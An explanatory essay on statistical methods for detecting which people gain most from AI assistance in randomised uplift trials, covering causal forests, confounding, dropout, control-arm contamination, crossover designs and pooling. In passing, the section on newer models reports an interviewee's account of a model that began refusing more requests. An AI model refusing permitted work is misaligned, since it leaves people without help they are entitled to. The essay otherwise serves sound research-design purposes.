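Venkatasubramaniam, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing effect heterogeneity of a randomized treatment using conditional inference trees*, warn that most flexible methods too often find differences that do not exist. Their method pairs each treated person with a control participant who has a similar predicted outcome. It then tests whether any characteristic predicts the difference within pairs, corrects for the number of characteristics tested, and splits the sample only if the result is significant. If no characteristic passes the test, the tree keeps everyone in a single group. This will often happen in a small trial, and a single group is easier to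 interpret than a forest that gives everybody a slightly different estimate.

### A causal forest with 263 people

Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forests in Practice*, applied a causal forest to a Canadian trial and then simulated how large the trial should have been. In 2019, researchers randomly assigned 285 low-income adults in British Columbia to receive either farmers' market coupons worth 21 Canadian dollars a week or no coupons. Afterwards, participants recorded everything they ate on one or two days, and the researchers scored their diets from 0 to 100. Among the 263 people with scores, the coupons changed the average score by −0.78 points (95% interval −3.89 to 2.33).

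Aktary and colleagues used a forest of 11,000 trees and twelve characteristics to look for groups that gained or lost. The forest's predictions varied visibly from person to person, but none of the team's checks showed that the variation was real.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration slope (1 if predicted differences are the right size) | 0.44 (P = 0.27) |
| Effect in the half with higher predictions minus effect in the other half | −2.25 points (−13.53 to 9.03) |
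| Area under the targeting curve | −1.02 (P = 0.77) |
| Regression interaction with body mass index (BMI) | 0.42 (−0.15 to 1.00) |
| Regression interaction with earlier diet score | 0.005 (−0.24 to 0.25) |
| Three-way interaction of coupons, BMI and earlier diet score | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) |

The targeting curve was nearly flat, and people with higher predictions did slightly worse than the others. The comparison of halves used only the 30% of participants the researchers had held out, about 79 people, which was too few for any model to make the comparison precise. The interval for the average effect implies that diet scores had a standard deviation of about 12.9 points among similar people. The formula for two equal halves then gives a standard error of 4 × 12.9/√79, or 5.8 points, almost exactly the value implied by the published interval.

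The forest's variable importance scores are less informative than they look. The top four characteristics, in order, were BMI, earlier diet score, age and years lived in Canada, which were the only ones measured on a continuous scale. Income and education, with four categories each, came next, and the six yes/no characteristics came last. The ranking therefore follows the number of places where a tree could split each characteristic, which is the order we would expect if none of them were moderators. When Aktary and colleagues added a measure of food insecurity with four levels, it also entered the top six. They acknowledge that importance scores tend to be higher for characteristics with many values, and recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses.

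Aktary and colleagues then simulated trials of different sizes, 200 of each, in which the coupons' effect differed by 5 points between people with less and more education. They fitted a forest to each trial and counted how often the calibration test was significant. It was significant in 40% of trials with 263 people, and the share reached 80% at about 1,050 people. In a simulated trial of that size, the calibration slope was 1.11 and the area under the targeting curve was 2.25, both clearly significant.

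Five points is about 0.39 standard deviations, close to the 0.408 gap between the education groups in Argentina. To discover a moderator that strong with a causal forest, researchers would therefore need roughly 1,000 people in an AI trial. If they instead named education in advance, and the less educated made up 40% of participants, as in the Canadian trial, we calculate that an ordinary interaction test would need about 870. This comparison understates how many extra people the search requires, because the calibration test in grf is one-sided, testing only for a positive slope. A one-sided interaction test would need about 680.

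Aktary and colleagues had expected causal forests to perform well in smaller samples. After their analysis, they advise researchers with moderate-sized trials to start with ordinary subgroup regressions and to use a forest only as an exploratory addition, with a simulation of its power. They also warn that a negative result from such a trial is not evidence that everyone responds alike.

### A stronger signal among 408 patients

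In one trial, an ordinary interaction test detected a difference in treatment effect that a causal forest's overall test missed. Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, reanalysed a trial of 408 patients in English intensive care units who had septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Half received early vasopressin and half the standard drug, norepinephrine. Within 28 days, 30.9% of the vasopressin group and 27.5% of the norepinephrine group had died, but the difference was not significant.

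Van Vogt and colleagues examined 49 characteristics in three ways. First, they tested each characteristic's interaction with treatment separately. The interaction with blood potassium had a P-value of 0.0004, or about 0.02 after the Bonferroni correction for 49 tests. Patients with more potassium did worse on vasopressin. Second, they fitted a lasso regression with all 49 interactions, which kept nine, including the one with potassium. Third, they fitted a causal forest, whose calibration slope was 0.732 with a P-value of 0.124.

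The forest did pick out the same characteristic. Potassium was the most common first split, at an average threshold of 4.68 millimoles per litre. Below that threshold, survival was 6.9 percentage points higher with vasopressin (−3.2 to 16.9). Above it, survival was 25.7 points lower (−36.8 to −14.6). Because the researchers used the same patients to choose the characteristic, set the threshold and estimate the effects, this gap of almost 33 points is probably too large and the intervals too narrow. Van Vogt and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for other trials to test.

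The result also depended on which characteristics Van Vogt and colleagues gave the forest. Doctors often combine potassium and other measurements into a summary score of how ill a patient is. When the researchers used such scores instead of the separate measurements, the calibration slope became −7.73 (P = 0.99) and there was no longer evidence of a difference. Researchers running an AI trial could miss a moderator in the same way if they combined typing speed, subject knowledge and experience with chatbots into a single skill score. But keeping them separate makes the search harder, because there are more characteristics to consider.

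Van Vogt and colleagues also simulated 1,000 trials with 1,000 people each, in which potassium determined who benefited. The forest identified potassium in every trial, and its average estimate of the threshold, 4.67, was almost exactly right. But it had only two characteristics to choose from, and the difference in benefit was as strong as in the real trial. The ordinary interaction test detected that difference in 99.5% of the trials. The forest's advantage was finding the threshold. When the researchers instead divided patients at a conventional level of 5.4, an interaction test detected the difference in 83.7% of the trials.

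### What a very large trial can show

The voting experiment that Künzel and colleagues reanalysed had 229,461 participants, almost 900 times as many as the food subsidy trial. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The difference in effect between two equal halves of the voters would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 15.7 points for cell culture in the biology trial.

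Künzel and colleagues had enough data to find a pattern that the original researchers had not found with simple linear models. The letter worked best on people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. A few people who had voted only once had significantly negative estimated effects, which fits reports that some recipients complained about the letter. An interaction test that assumes a straight line can easily miss a peak in the middle, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. The gains from AI assistance could plausibly peak in this way, among people of intermediate skill. Flexible methods are well suited to finding such a peak, but only in samples far larger than those of most AI trials.

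### Have AI trials used these methods?

No human-uplift trial seems to have published a meta-learner or causal forest analysis, though one may have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues, Cruces and colleagues, and Anand and Idan all tested interactions, and the researchers at Alibaba divided their agents into fifths and compared them. The case for using the newer methods in AI trials therefore rests on simulations and on evidence from education, nutrition, medicine and politics.

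That evidence probably carries over reasonably well, because the difficulty depends mainly on the number of participants and how much uplift varies, whatever the treatment is. The methods may perform better in AI trials if uplift varies more than the effects of a typical social programme. When Miratrix and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of the effects from 0.2 to 0.4, the rank correlation for the S-learner with BART rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The error from predicting the average effect for everyone nearly doubled, so more methods became worth using. But researchers don't know before a trial how much uplift will vary, and they can't estimate it well afterwards if the trial is small.

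A few existing AI trials are large enough to give these methods a serious try. The Alibaba experiment had 5,940 agents, and in the simulations with 5,000 people, the S-learner with BART had a rank correlation of about 0.66. The Argentine trial, with 1,174 participants, is close to the minimum sample size that Aktary and colleagues calculated. It would make a good first test because a planned comparison has already shown that education moderates uplift. Researchers could fit a causal forest using education and the other characteristics recorded before the trial, and see whether it ranks less educated participants higher without anyone specifying education as a moderator in advance.

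## What can still mislead after random assignment?

Suppose a causal forest ranked the less educated people in the Argentine trial higher, and the ranking held up on new participants. Random assignment would then justify the conclusion that AI access raised scores more among the less educated. It would not show that education was the reason, because the trial did not randomise education, and less educated people differ from the others in many ways that might affect how much AI helps them.

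Uneven skill with AI can easily confound a comparison of uplift between groups, such as engineers and historians. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human-uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, warn that it can also confound the estimated effect of AI. In a randomised trial, this can happen only by chance or through problems such as dropout. By chance, 12 people in the AI arm of the biology trial and three in the control arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, but the confidence interval for the average effect already allows for such imbalances.

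### A moderator need not be a cause

Suppose a hypothetical trial has equal numbers of computing and humanities students. AI adds 20 points to a student's test score if they have used chatbots a lot and 5 points if they haven't, whatever they study. Most of the experienced users study computing.

| Field | Share with AI experience | Uplift, experienced | Uplift, inexperienced | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
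| Computing | 80% | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Humanities | 20% | 20 | 5 | 8 |

If the researchers record only field of study, they will find that computing students gain 9 points more. That estimate is unbiased, and a larger trial would only make it more precise. If they also record AI experience and compare students with the same experience, the difference between the fields disappears. A regression with both interactions would give 15 points for experience and zero for field.

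Whether the missing measurement matters depends on how the result will be used. If a university only wants to give a few AI licences to the students who will gain most, it can choose by field and do fairly well. But if it wants humanities students to gain more, it needs to know why they gain less. If the cause is inexperience with chatbots, practice could add up to 12 points to their average uplift, while teaching them programming would add nothing. But experience was not randomly assigned either, so experienced users may gain more because they are more curious or write clearer English.

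The methods in earlier sections do not solve this problem. A causal forest that splits on field can rank people usefully and pass every test on held-out participants, because those tests measure whether the ranking predicts uplift, not why it does. Separating two correlated characteristics also takes more data. Field and experience have a correlation of 0.6 in this example, so estimating either interaction while adjusting for the other takes about 56% more participants than estimating it alone.

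### Noisy, self-rated and late measurements

Recording the right characteristic badly can be almost as misleading as leaving it out. Suppose that the questionnaire puts one student in five in the wrong experience group, at random. The uplift in each recorded group is then:

| Recorded experience | Computing | Humanities | Difference between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 19.1 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
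| Inexperienced | 12.5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

Half of the humanities students recorded as experienced are inexperienced, because so few humanities students have experience that false reports of it are as common as true ones. Field and experience therefore seem equally important, with a difference of 6.6 points each, although the true differences are zero for field and 15 for experience. If an analyst adjusts for a noisy measure of experience and still finds a difference between fields, that difference may reflect experience the measure missed.

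Self-ratings are a common source of such noise. Anand and Idan compared students' ratings of their own knowledge with their exam scores before the trial, and found correlations of 0.71 for machine learning in general and 0.60 for language models. If a rating has a correlation of 0.60 with the real trait, a trial needs 2.8 times as many people to detect the same moderator. At 0.71 it needs twice as many. (Exams are noisy too, so the ratings may be somewhat better than these correlations suggest.)

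A characteristic should also be measured before random assignment, because AI access might change the answers. Hong and colleagues collected what they call baseline surveys at the fifth session of the biology trial, when participants had spent 16 hours in the laboratory, half of them with AI. The paper does not itemise the surveys, so it is unclear which measures this affects. AI access would not change answers about age or education, but it might change how participants rated their earlier experience.

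Part of the biology experience score concerns pipetting, which was the first task of the trial. The median participant passed it after about two days with AI and three days without, so participants in the two arms had different recent experience of pipetting when they answered the questions about it. Those in the AI arm rated their pipetting experience slightly higher, at 2.6 against 2.3 out of 6, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

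The trial itself is more likely to have affected how participants rated their experience with AI models. After four sessions with leading models, people may have changed their idea of what counts as experienced. If people whom AI had helped also rated themselves higher, the rating would partly measure the uplift it is supposed to predict. The two arms gave similar average answers about how useful and how easy AI models are, which is evidence against a large shift, but changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The Alibaba experiment avoided this problem by grouping agents by their earlier ratings.

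### What people do during the trial

Comparing participants' gains by how much they used AI can mislead. In the biology trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some exchanged almost no text with the models over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user reached 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Four in ten never uploaded an image.

Neither tokens per session nor uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each additional standard deviation of tokens per session (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), and the odds ratio for uploaded images was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues think this argues against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success, but the evidence is weak. The interval for tokens includes odds nearly three times as high, and the comparison is between members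 of the AI arm, who were not randomised to different levels of use. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask questions, which could make heavy use look worthless even if every answer helped. A very determined participant might ask more questions and be more likely to succeed even without AI, which would bias the result the other way.

Behaviour that researchers can measure in both arms can also mislead, because access to AI may change it. Hong and colleagues tested whether the number of YouTube searches moderated uplift and found no significant interaction (a ratio of 0.66, with an interval from 0.27 to 1.65). This unplanned test does not show much either way. People with AI searched the internet less, so those who still made many searches probably differ from people in the control arm who made the same number. Comparing these two groups therefore does not isolate the effect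 of AI.

#### Groups defined by what people would do

Principal stratification is meant to fix this by grouping people according to how they would behave under each assignment. Whether someone would use AI heavily if given access is settled before assignment, just as age is, so the uplift of would-be heavy users is well defined. But nobody can tell which members of the control arm belong to that group.

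Suppose half the people in the AI arm use the chatbot heavily, and 80% of them succeed, compared with 58% of the light users. In the control arm, 55% succeed. The table shows three possibilities that fit these results equally well.

| Success without AI, would-be heavy users | Success without AI, would-be light users | Uplift, heavy users | Uplift, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 25 points | 3 points |
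| 66% | 44% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 70% | 40% | 10 points | 18 points |

The uplift of heavy users could lie anywhere between −20 and 70 points. To narrow the range, researchers have to make an assumption, such as that heavy and light users with the same characteristics before the trial would do equally well without AI. The trial cannot test that assumption. It is safer to predict heavy use from characteristics measured beforehand and compare the two arms among people with a high prediction. This gives the uplift of people who are likely to use AI heavily, a slightly different group from those who actually do.

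Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that Imai and colleagues used principal stratification in 2023 to study a judge who made pretrial release decisions and saw an algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases. Wang and Baiocchi define effects for the decisions in which a person would disagree with the algorithm when working alone but follow its advice when shown it. This is appealing because those are the cases where advice changes the decision, but researchers again see only the decision made with advice or the one made without it, never both.

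#### Access and use

Instrumental variables answer a narrower question, which is how much the use of AI changes results, as opposed to the offer of it. Agents at Alibaba could ignore the assistant's suggestions, so Ni and colleagues used random access as an "instrument", meaning something that changes how much people use AI and affects their results in no other way. In the simplest case the calculation is a division:

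effect of use = effect of access / difference in use between the arms

Suppose using AI adds 20 points for everybody, but novices use it on 80% of tasks and experts on 30%. Access then adds 16 points for novices and 6 for experts. Dividing each gain by the share of tasks on which the group uses AI gives 20 points for both. Access helps experts less only because they use AI less, and an employer would want to know this before concluding that AI doesn't help experts. At Alibaba, the best agents used the assistant less often than others and followed it less closely. Their estimated loss per chat in which they used it is therefore larger than their loss from access.

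The division assumes that access affects outcomes only through use. That might fail if, for example, an assistant that opens every chat with a suggestion distracts an agent who ignores it. The result also applies only to people whose use depends on having access. It does not cover people who would never use the tool, and it does not show whether the heaviest users gain most. The correction was small in the biology trial, where all but two of the 77 people in the AI arm used the models. Allowing for those two raises the estimated uplift in cell culture from 13.6 to 13.9 points.

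### Dropout

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. In the biology trial, 13 people in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in the main analysis and counted those who left without succeeding as failures. Excluding these 25 people, which left 128, raised the difference in cell culture success from 13.6 to 17.2 points and made it statistically significant (P = 0.025 instead of 0.059). I would trust the 13.6-point figure more, because the people who stay when they have AI may differ from those who stay without it, even if almost equal numbers leave each arm.

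Uneven dropout can also make a trait look like a moderator when it isn't one. Suppose AI access raises everyone's score by 5 points, and each arm has 100 people skilled with AI, who average 65 in the AI arm and 60 in the control arm. The 20 best of these people in the control arm, who average 80, quit because they are annoyed at losing AI. The remaining 80 average 55, so the measured uplift for skilled people is 10 points. If no unskilled people quit, their measured uplift stays at 5 points, and skill with AI wrongly appears to double the benefit of access.

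Something like this could have happened in the trial by Anand and Idan, where dropout was also higher in the control arm. Students who preferred to learn with AI tended to be more skilled with it, although the correlation was only 0.26. Those who left mostly gave illness or their schedules as the reason. Without those students' exam results, we cannot tell how much of the reported advantage of skilled users comes from dropout.

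### When the control arm gets AI as well

People assigned to the control arm may use AI anyway. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects much more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit, the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by 1 − c.

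This matters for moderators because some people are more likely to cheat than others. Suppose AI adds 10 points for everybody, and 30% of the experienced AI users in the control arm use it against the rules, while none of the inexperienced people do. The estimated uplift will be 7 points for experienced users and 10 for the rest. In the biology trial, the best estimate was also that people new to AI gained more. But only four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of the sessions, and another seven gave no answer. That is probably too few people to explain most of the estimated difference.

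AI can also reach the control arm indirectly. Anand and Idan let students in the control arm learn from their peers, some of whom may have had ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging.

Participants also know which arm they are in, so their expectations can affect the results. People who expect AI to help a lot may try harder with it, or give up sooner without it, and so appear to benefit from it more than they really do. Expectations can also change during a trial. Between weeks two and eight of the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

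### Ceilings, floors and chosen tasks

A pass mark can hide uplift in a group that nearly always passes. If 95% of experts succeed without AI, their measured uplift cannot exceed 5 percentage points, however much easier AI makes the work. In the pipetting task, for example, about 78% of the control arm and 82% of the AI arm eventually passed, a small and non-significant difference. But the median number of attempts needed was eight without AI and five with it.

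Tasks that almost everybody fails hide gains in the same way. Few people finished the hardest tasks in the biology trial, but when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of the steps had more people completing them in the AI arm than in the control arm. If beginners gain mostly at the early steps and stronger participants at the last one, counting only finished tasks will make stronger participants appear to gain more.

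Results for a single task can also mislead when participants choose which tasks to work on. In the biology trial, they could work on several at once, and time spent on one left less for the others. A group could therefore show high uplift in cell culture partly because AI led its members to put off cloning DNA.

Participants also had to pass some tasks before they could attempt others, such as cell culture before virus production. The published rates imply that 14 of 77 people with AI and nine of 76 without it succeeded at virus production, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Among those who had passed cell culture, the figures are 14 of 53 and nine of 42, a difference of 5.0 points. The second comparison leaves out people who never had the chance to attempt virus production, but it understates the uplift if AI helped some weaker participants through cell culture, because those who passed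 with AI would then be less able on average than those who passed without it.

### Does the result carry over to other people?

Even if a subgroup difference in one trial is real and accurately measured, it may not hold outside that trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task and AI system.

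The computing and humanities students show how a moderator found in one setting can be absent in another. If 60% of the students in each field at another university had experience with AI, both fields would gain 14 points on average, even though the effects on experienced and inexperienced students were unchanged. Researchers who had measured experience could have predicted this by adjusting for the new mix, while those who knew only the students' fields would have expected gains of 17 and 8 points.

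In many trials, researchers cannot recruit the people they most want to study. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real attackers, so they rely on students or professionals with different motives. One interviewee used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. The biology trial recruited its participants around Boston, paid them by the hour and supplied a stocked laboratory. A finding about which of them gained most might not apply to people who have to obtain their own equipment and materials in secret.

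### Newer models and more practised users

Even the average uplift can change greatly with the task and the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of uplift studies, lists a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among 57 novices on such tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.4-fold gain on a typical laboratory task, using models of the same generation. The same comparison includes a trial of two Anthropic models, with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The trial reported no significance test, so some of the gap may be chance. Still, if averages differ this much,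 there is little reason to expect differences between groups to stay the same across tasks and models.

The model may change before a trial ends. One interviewee described a model that began refusing more requests although its name hadn't changed. In the biology trial, the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Everyone in the arm received each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures access to a changing set of models. People who finished cell culture in July had only the older models, while slower participants could also use the newer ones.

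Users change as well. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people adapt to a tool as they keep using it. They separate four effects:

- The immediate effect is what assistance does when someone receives it for the first time.
- The habituation effect is how much that changes after regular use.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, and compares regular use with no use at all.
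- The skilling effect compares people who lose the tool after regular use with people who never had it. A negative value means that they have lost skill.

Their formulas assume a tool that stays the same and gives one recommendation per decision, which does not describe a chatbot, but they argue that the same ideas apply. An invented example shows why this matters for who gains most:

| Group | Immediate effect | Habituation effect | Global effect |
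|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | +12 | −6 | +6 |
| Experts | −2 | +10 | +8 |

A one-day trial would find that novices gain and experts lose. A trial lasting some months would find that experts gain more, perhaps because they have learned when to ignore the tool while novices have stopped checking its answers. Both results would be correct for the period they covered. The Argentine researchers measured something close to a skilling effect when they took the assistant away. They found a lasting gain among the less educated, but participants had used the assistant for only one session.

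Several interviewees had similar concerns. One, from an AI company, expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform with the same model after years of practice. Trials usually measure current performance, but safety decisions often depend on performance after practice. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the biology trial, describes the result as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later studies.

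Repeating a trial with every new model would help, but unlike a benchmark, each repeat needs new participants. The control arm is also becoming harder to define. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search results to create a group without AI. As more everyday software includes AI, the useful comparison may be between a new model and the tools people already have. The groups that gain most from that upgrade might not be the ones that gained most from their first chatbot.

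## Which trial designs learn more from few participants?

Researchers who must repeat their trials with each new generation of models will rarely have thousands of participants every time. But they can learn more from the participants they have, mainly by measuring each person's performance better and choosing carefully whom to recruit.

### Testing each person with and without AI

In most uplift trials each person belongs to one arm, so lasting differences in ability blur the comparison between the arms. If everyone does some tasks with AI and some without, a person's ability affects both sets of results and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Suppose each of N people does k tasks with AI and k without, and chance decides which are which:

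variance of the average uplift = (u² + 2t²/k)/N

Here u is the standard deviation of true uplift across people, and t is the standard deviation of one person's results from task to task. The variance is four times as large for the difference in uplift between two equal groups.

The table applies this to invented scores whose standard deviation without AI is 20 points. Half the variance comes from ability and half from the task and luck (t² = 200), and u is 10 points.

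| Design | Standard error, average uplift | Standard error, difference between halves | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people in separate arms, one task each | 3.5 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 150 people in separate arms, ten tasks each | 2.7 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 150 people, one task with AI and one without | 1.8 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 150 people, five tasks with AI and five without | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6 |
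| 16 people, eight tasks with AI and eight without | 3.1 | 6.1 | 17 |
| 16 people, unlimited tasks | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14 |

A trial in which 16 people each do 16 tasks measures the average uplift slightly better than one in which 150 people each do one task. But extra tasks per person don't reduce u², so they soon stop improving comparisons between kinds of people. Spreading a similar total number of tasks over 150 people lowers the smallest detectable difference from 17 points to 10. With only eight people per group, it is also hard to say what the groups represent, since the eight novices may happen to be younger or keener than the eight experts.

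*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) used this design. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. METR then examined more features of the setting (21) than there were developers to see which might explain the slowdown. The 246 tasks provide some evidence about features that vary from task to task, but for features of the developer, such as earlier experience with AI, there were only 16 values to compare.

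Another weakness appeared in the follow-up, where more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR (2026) considers its newer data unreliable mainly for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time properly when developers ran several AI agents at once. It thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, and that the refusals make the measured gain too small. Refusals are an even bigger problem for a study of who gains most, because the people who won't work without AI are probably among those who gain most from it.

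### Carry-over

The design also assumes that using AI on one task does not change how people do the next. Suppose AI adds 10 points for everybody, but novices learn enough from it to keep 6 of those points on later tasks without AI, while experts keep 1. Measured against those later tasks, the uplift is 4 points for novices and 9 for experts, so experts wrongly appear to gain more.

Wang and Baiocchi prove that if results steadily improve or worsen with each earlier use of AI, randomising task by task always gives a biased estimate of the effect of regular use compared with no use. They propose a "stepped double wedge" instead, in which some people always have AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different points in the trial. This separates the immediate effect of AI from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. However, each comparison involves few people. With 150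 people and five periods, we calculate from their formulas that only about 41 would contribute to the comparison of constant use with no use in the last period. Wang and Baiocchi suggest ordinary separate arms when participants are scarce.

Switching between AI and no AI therefore suits work where there are many tasks and people learn little from one to the next, such as fixing bugs in familiar code. It would not have suited the biology trial, because someone who had learned from a chatbot how to keep cells alive would still know how when working without AI.

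### A baseline test of the same skill

A trial with separate arms can recover much of the lost precision if everyone takes a test of the same skill, without AI, before random assignment. Adjusting for this baseline score multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the baseline and final scores. With a correlation of 0.5, 150 people give as much precision as 200 would without the adjustment, and with a correlation of 0.7, they give as much as 294 would. Precision improves just as much for the difference between groups, provided that the baseline predicts final scores about equally well in both arms. It may predict less well in the AI arm if people mostly paste in the chatbot's answers.

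*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends such a test partly because it expects skill at the task and skill with AI to be the strongest moderators. The test takes participants' time and gives both arms the same practice at the task. A short test may be too noisy to help much, and complete beginners may all score close to zero.

### Scoring progress instead of pass or fail

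When few people finish a task, most participants in a pass/fail analysis tell researchers very little. Hong and colleagues therefore also recorded the furthest step each person reached on four of the five laboratory tasks. For each task they fitted an ordinal regression, which in simplified form is:

log odds of getting beyond step j = a_j + b × W

Each step has its own a_j, because some steps are harder than others, but b is the same for every step. This amounts to assuming that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

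A standard approximation shows how much such a score can add. If the arms are equal and p_j is the share of people whose furthest point is step j, then:

variance of b = 12/(N × (1 − sum of p_j³))

With N participants, the variance of the estimated log odds ratio is 72/N for a pass that only 6% achieve and 12.3/N for a score with six equally common levels. Pass/fail scoring would therefore need almost six times as many participants to match the precision of scoring progress. When 62% pass, as in cell culture, it would need only 38% more.

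Time to success can also be a finer-grained outcome than whether participants succeed. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02), while the difference in how many succeeded was not quite significant (P = 0.059). But participants were working on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat time to success as a measure of general efficiency.

The AI arm was behind the control arm at only one recorded step, the last step of DNA assembly. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct ones about as often as the control arm did. Anyone assessing misuse should therefore report the final step separately, since a model that gets people started faster may not help them finish.

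*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, recommends dividing tasks into independent segments. Someone who fails one segment can start the next with materials that work. Everyone provides data on every segment, but the trial no longer tests whether people can complete the whole task unaided.

### Recruiting for one comparison

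The easiest improvement is often to recruit equal numbers from the two groups that matter most, since uneven groups can raise the required sample by half or more. If the moderator is a test score and uplift changes with it in a straight line, we calculate that recruiting only from the top and bottom thirds needs about a third fewer participants than recruiting across the whole range. But researchers have to screen 225 people to find 150, and they cannot discover whether people in the middle gain most. They also have to reweight the average uplift for it to describe the population.

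The guidelines recommend randomising separately within each group, which guarantees that both groups split evenly between the arms. For groups of 75, this improves precision by only about 1% over tossing a coin for each person, but it matters more for smaller groups. The biology trial randomised separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, but only to ensure there was enough laboratory space.

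Naming only one or two moderators in advance also helps. With a Bonferroni correction, testing two moderators instead of one requires about 21% more participants, a far smaller increase than testing ten would require.

### Predicted performance as a single moderator

If researchers suspect that weaker performers gain more, and have data on many characteristics that each predict performance a little, they can combine those characteristics into one moderator. They use the control arm to fit a model that predicts scores without AI, apply it to everyone in both arms, and test whether uplift differs between people with high and low predicted scores. This replaces many interaction tests with one, but it will miss a moderator that is unrelated to performance without AI, such as language in the first section's invented trial.

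Overfitting is a serious risk here because it produces the pattern researchers are looking for. The model fits some of the control participants' luck along with their ability, so a control participant's prediction may be low partly because they had a bad day, or high partly because they had a good one. Predictions for people in the AI arm contain none of their own luck, so comparing the arms makes AI look too helpful for people with low predictions and not helpful enough for the rest.

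Suppose a linear regression predicts the scores of 75 control participants from ten characteristics that truly explain 30% of the variation, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Even if AI raises everyone's score by the same amount, we calculate that the half with lower predicted scores would appear to gain about 5 points more than the other half.

Cross-fitting the predictions for both arms largely solves this, because no control participant's score then affects their own prediction. But it also makes the predictions noisier, which makes any real difference look smaller. A baseline test avoids the problem altogether because it doesn't require fitting a model.

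### Partial pooling

If researchers want to report uplift for several groups, they can treat the groups as related instead of estimating each one alone. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that the groups' true uplifts come from a common distribution, and pulls each group's estimate towards the average:

pooled estimate = average + B × (group's own estimate − average)

B = v²/(v² + standard error²)

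Here v is the standard deviation of true uplift between groups. Small groups have larger standard errors, so their estimates move further. The table shows an invented trial of 150 people in four fields, where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With v assumed to be 5, the average is about 10.

| People in group | Group's own estimate | Standard error | B | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
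| 60 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 12 | 6.3 | 0.38 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 4 | 7.3 | 0.32 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 23 | 8.9 | 0.24 | 13.1 |

Pooling shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest groups from 19 points to 5. This usually makes the estimates more accurate overall and keeps a small group from dominating the results by luck. But if the group of 20 really gains 23 points, the pooled estimate leaves out most of its advantage. The result also depends on v, which is hard to estimate from only four groups. If v were 10 instead of 5, the pooled estimate for the smallest group would be 17.5 instead of 13.1.

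Hong and colleagues partially pooled results across tasks rather than across kinds of people. In the raw data, the success rate on the three core tasks together was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). In their model, which also allowed for differences in skill between participants, the ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The estimate moved from a small loss to a gain because the model also used results from individual tasks on which the AI arm had done better. This pooling is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree on all the tasks, but misleading if its effect on the full sequence of core tasks is different.

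### Combining several trials

The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, one of its co-authors wrote in a post for METR. The co-author recommends running a new trial about every six months, perhaps with AI companies sharing the cost. If the results were combined, no single trial would have to be large enough to find moderators by itself.

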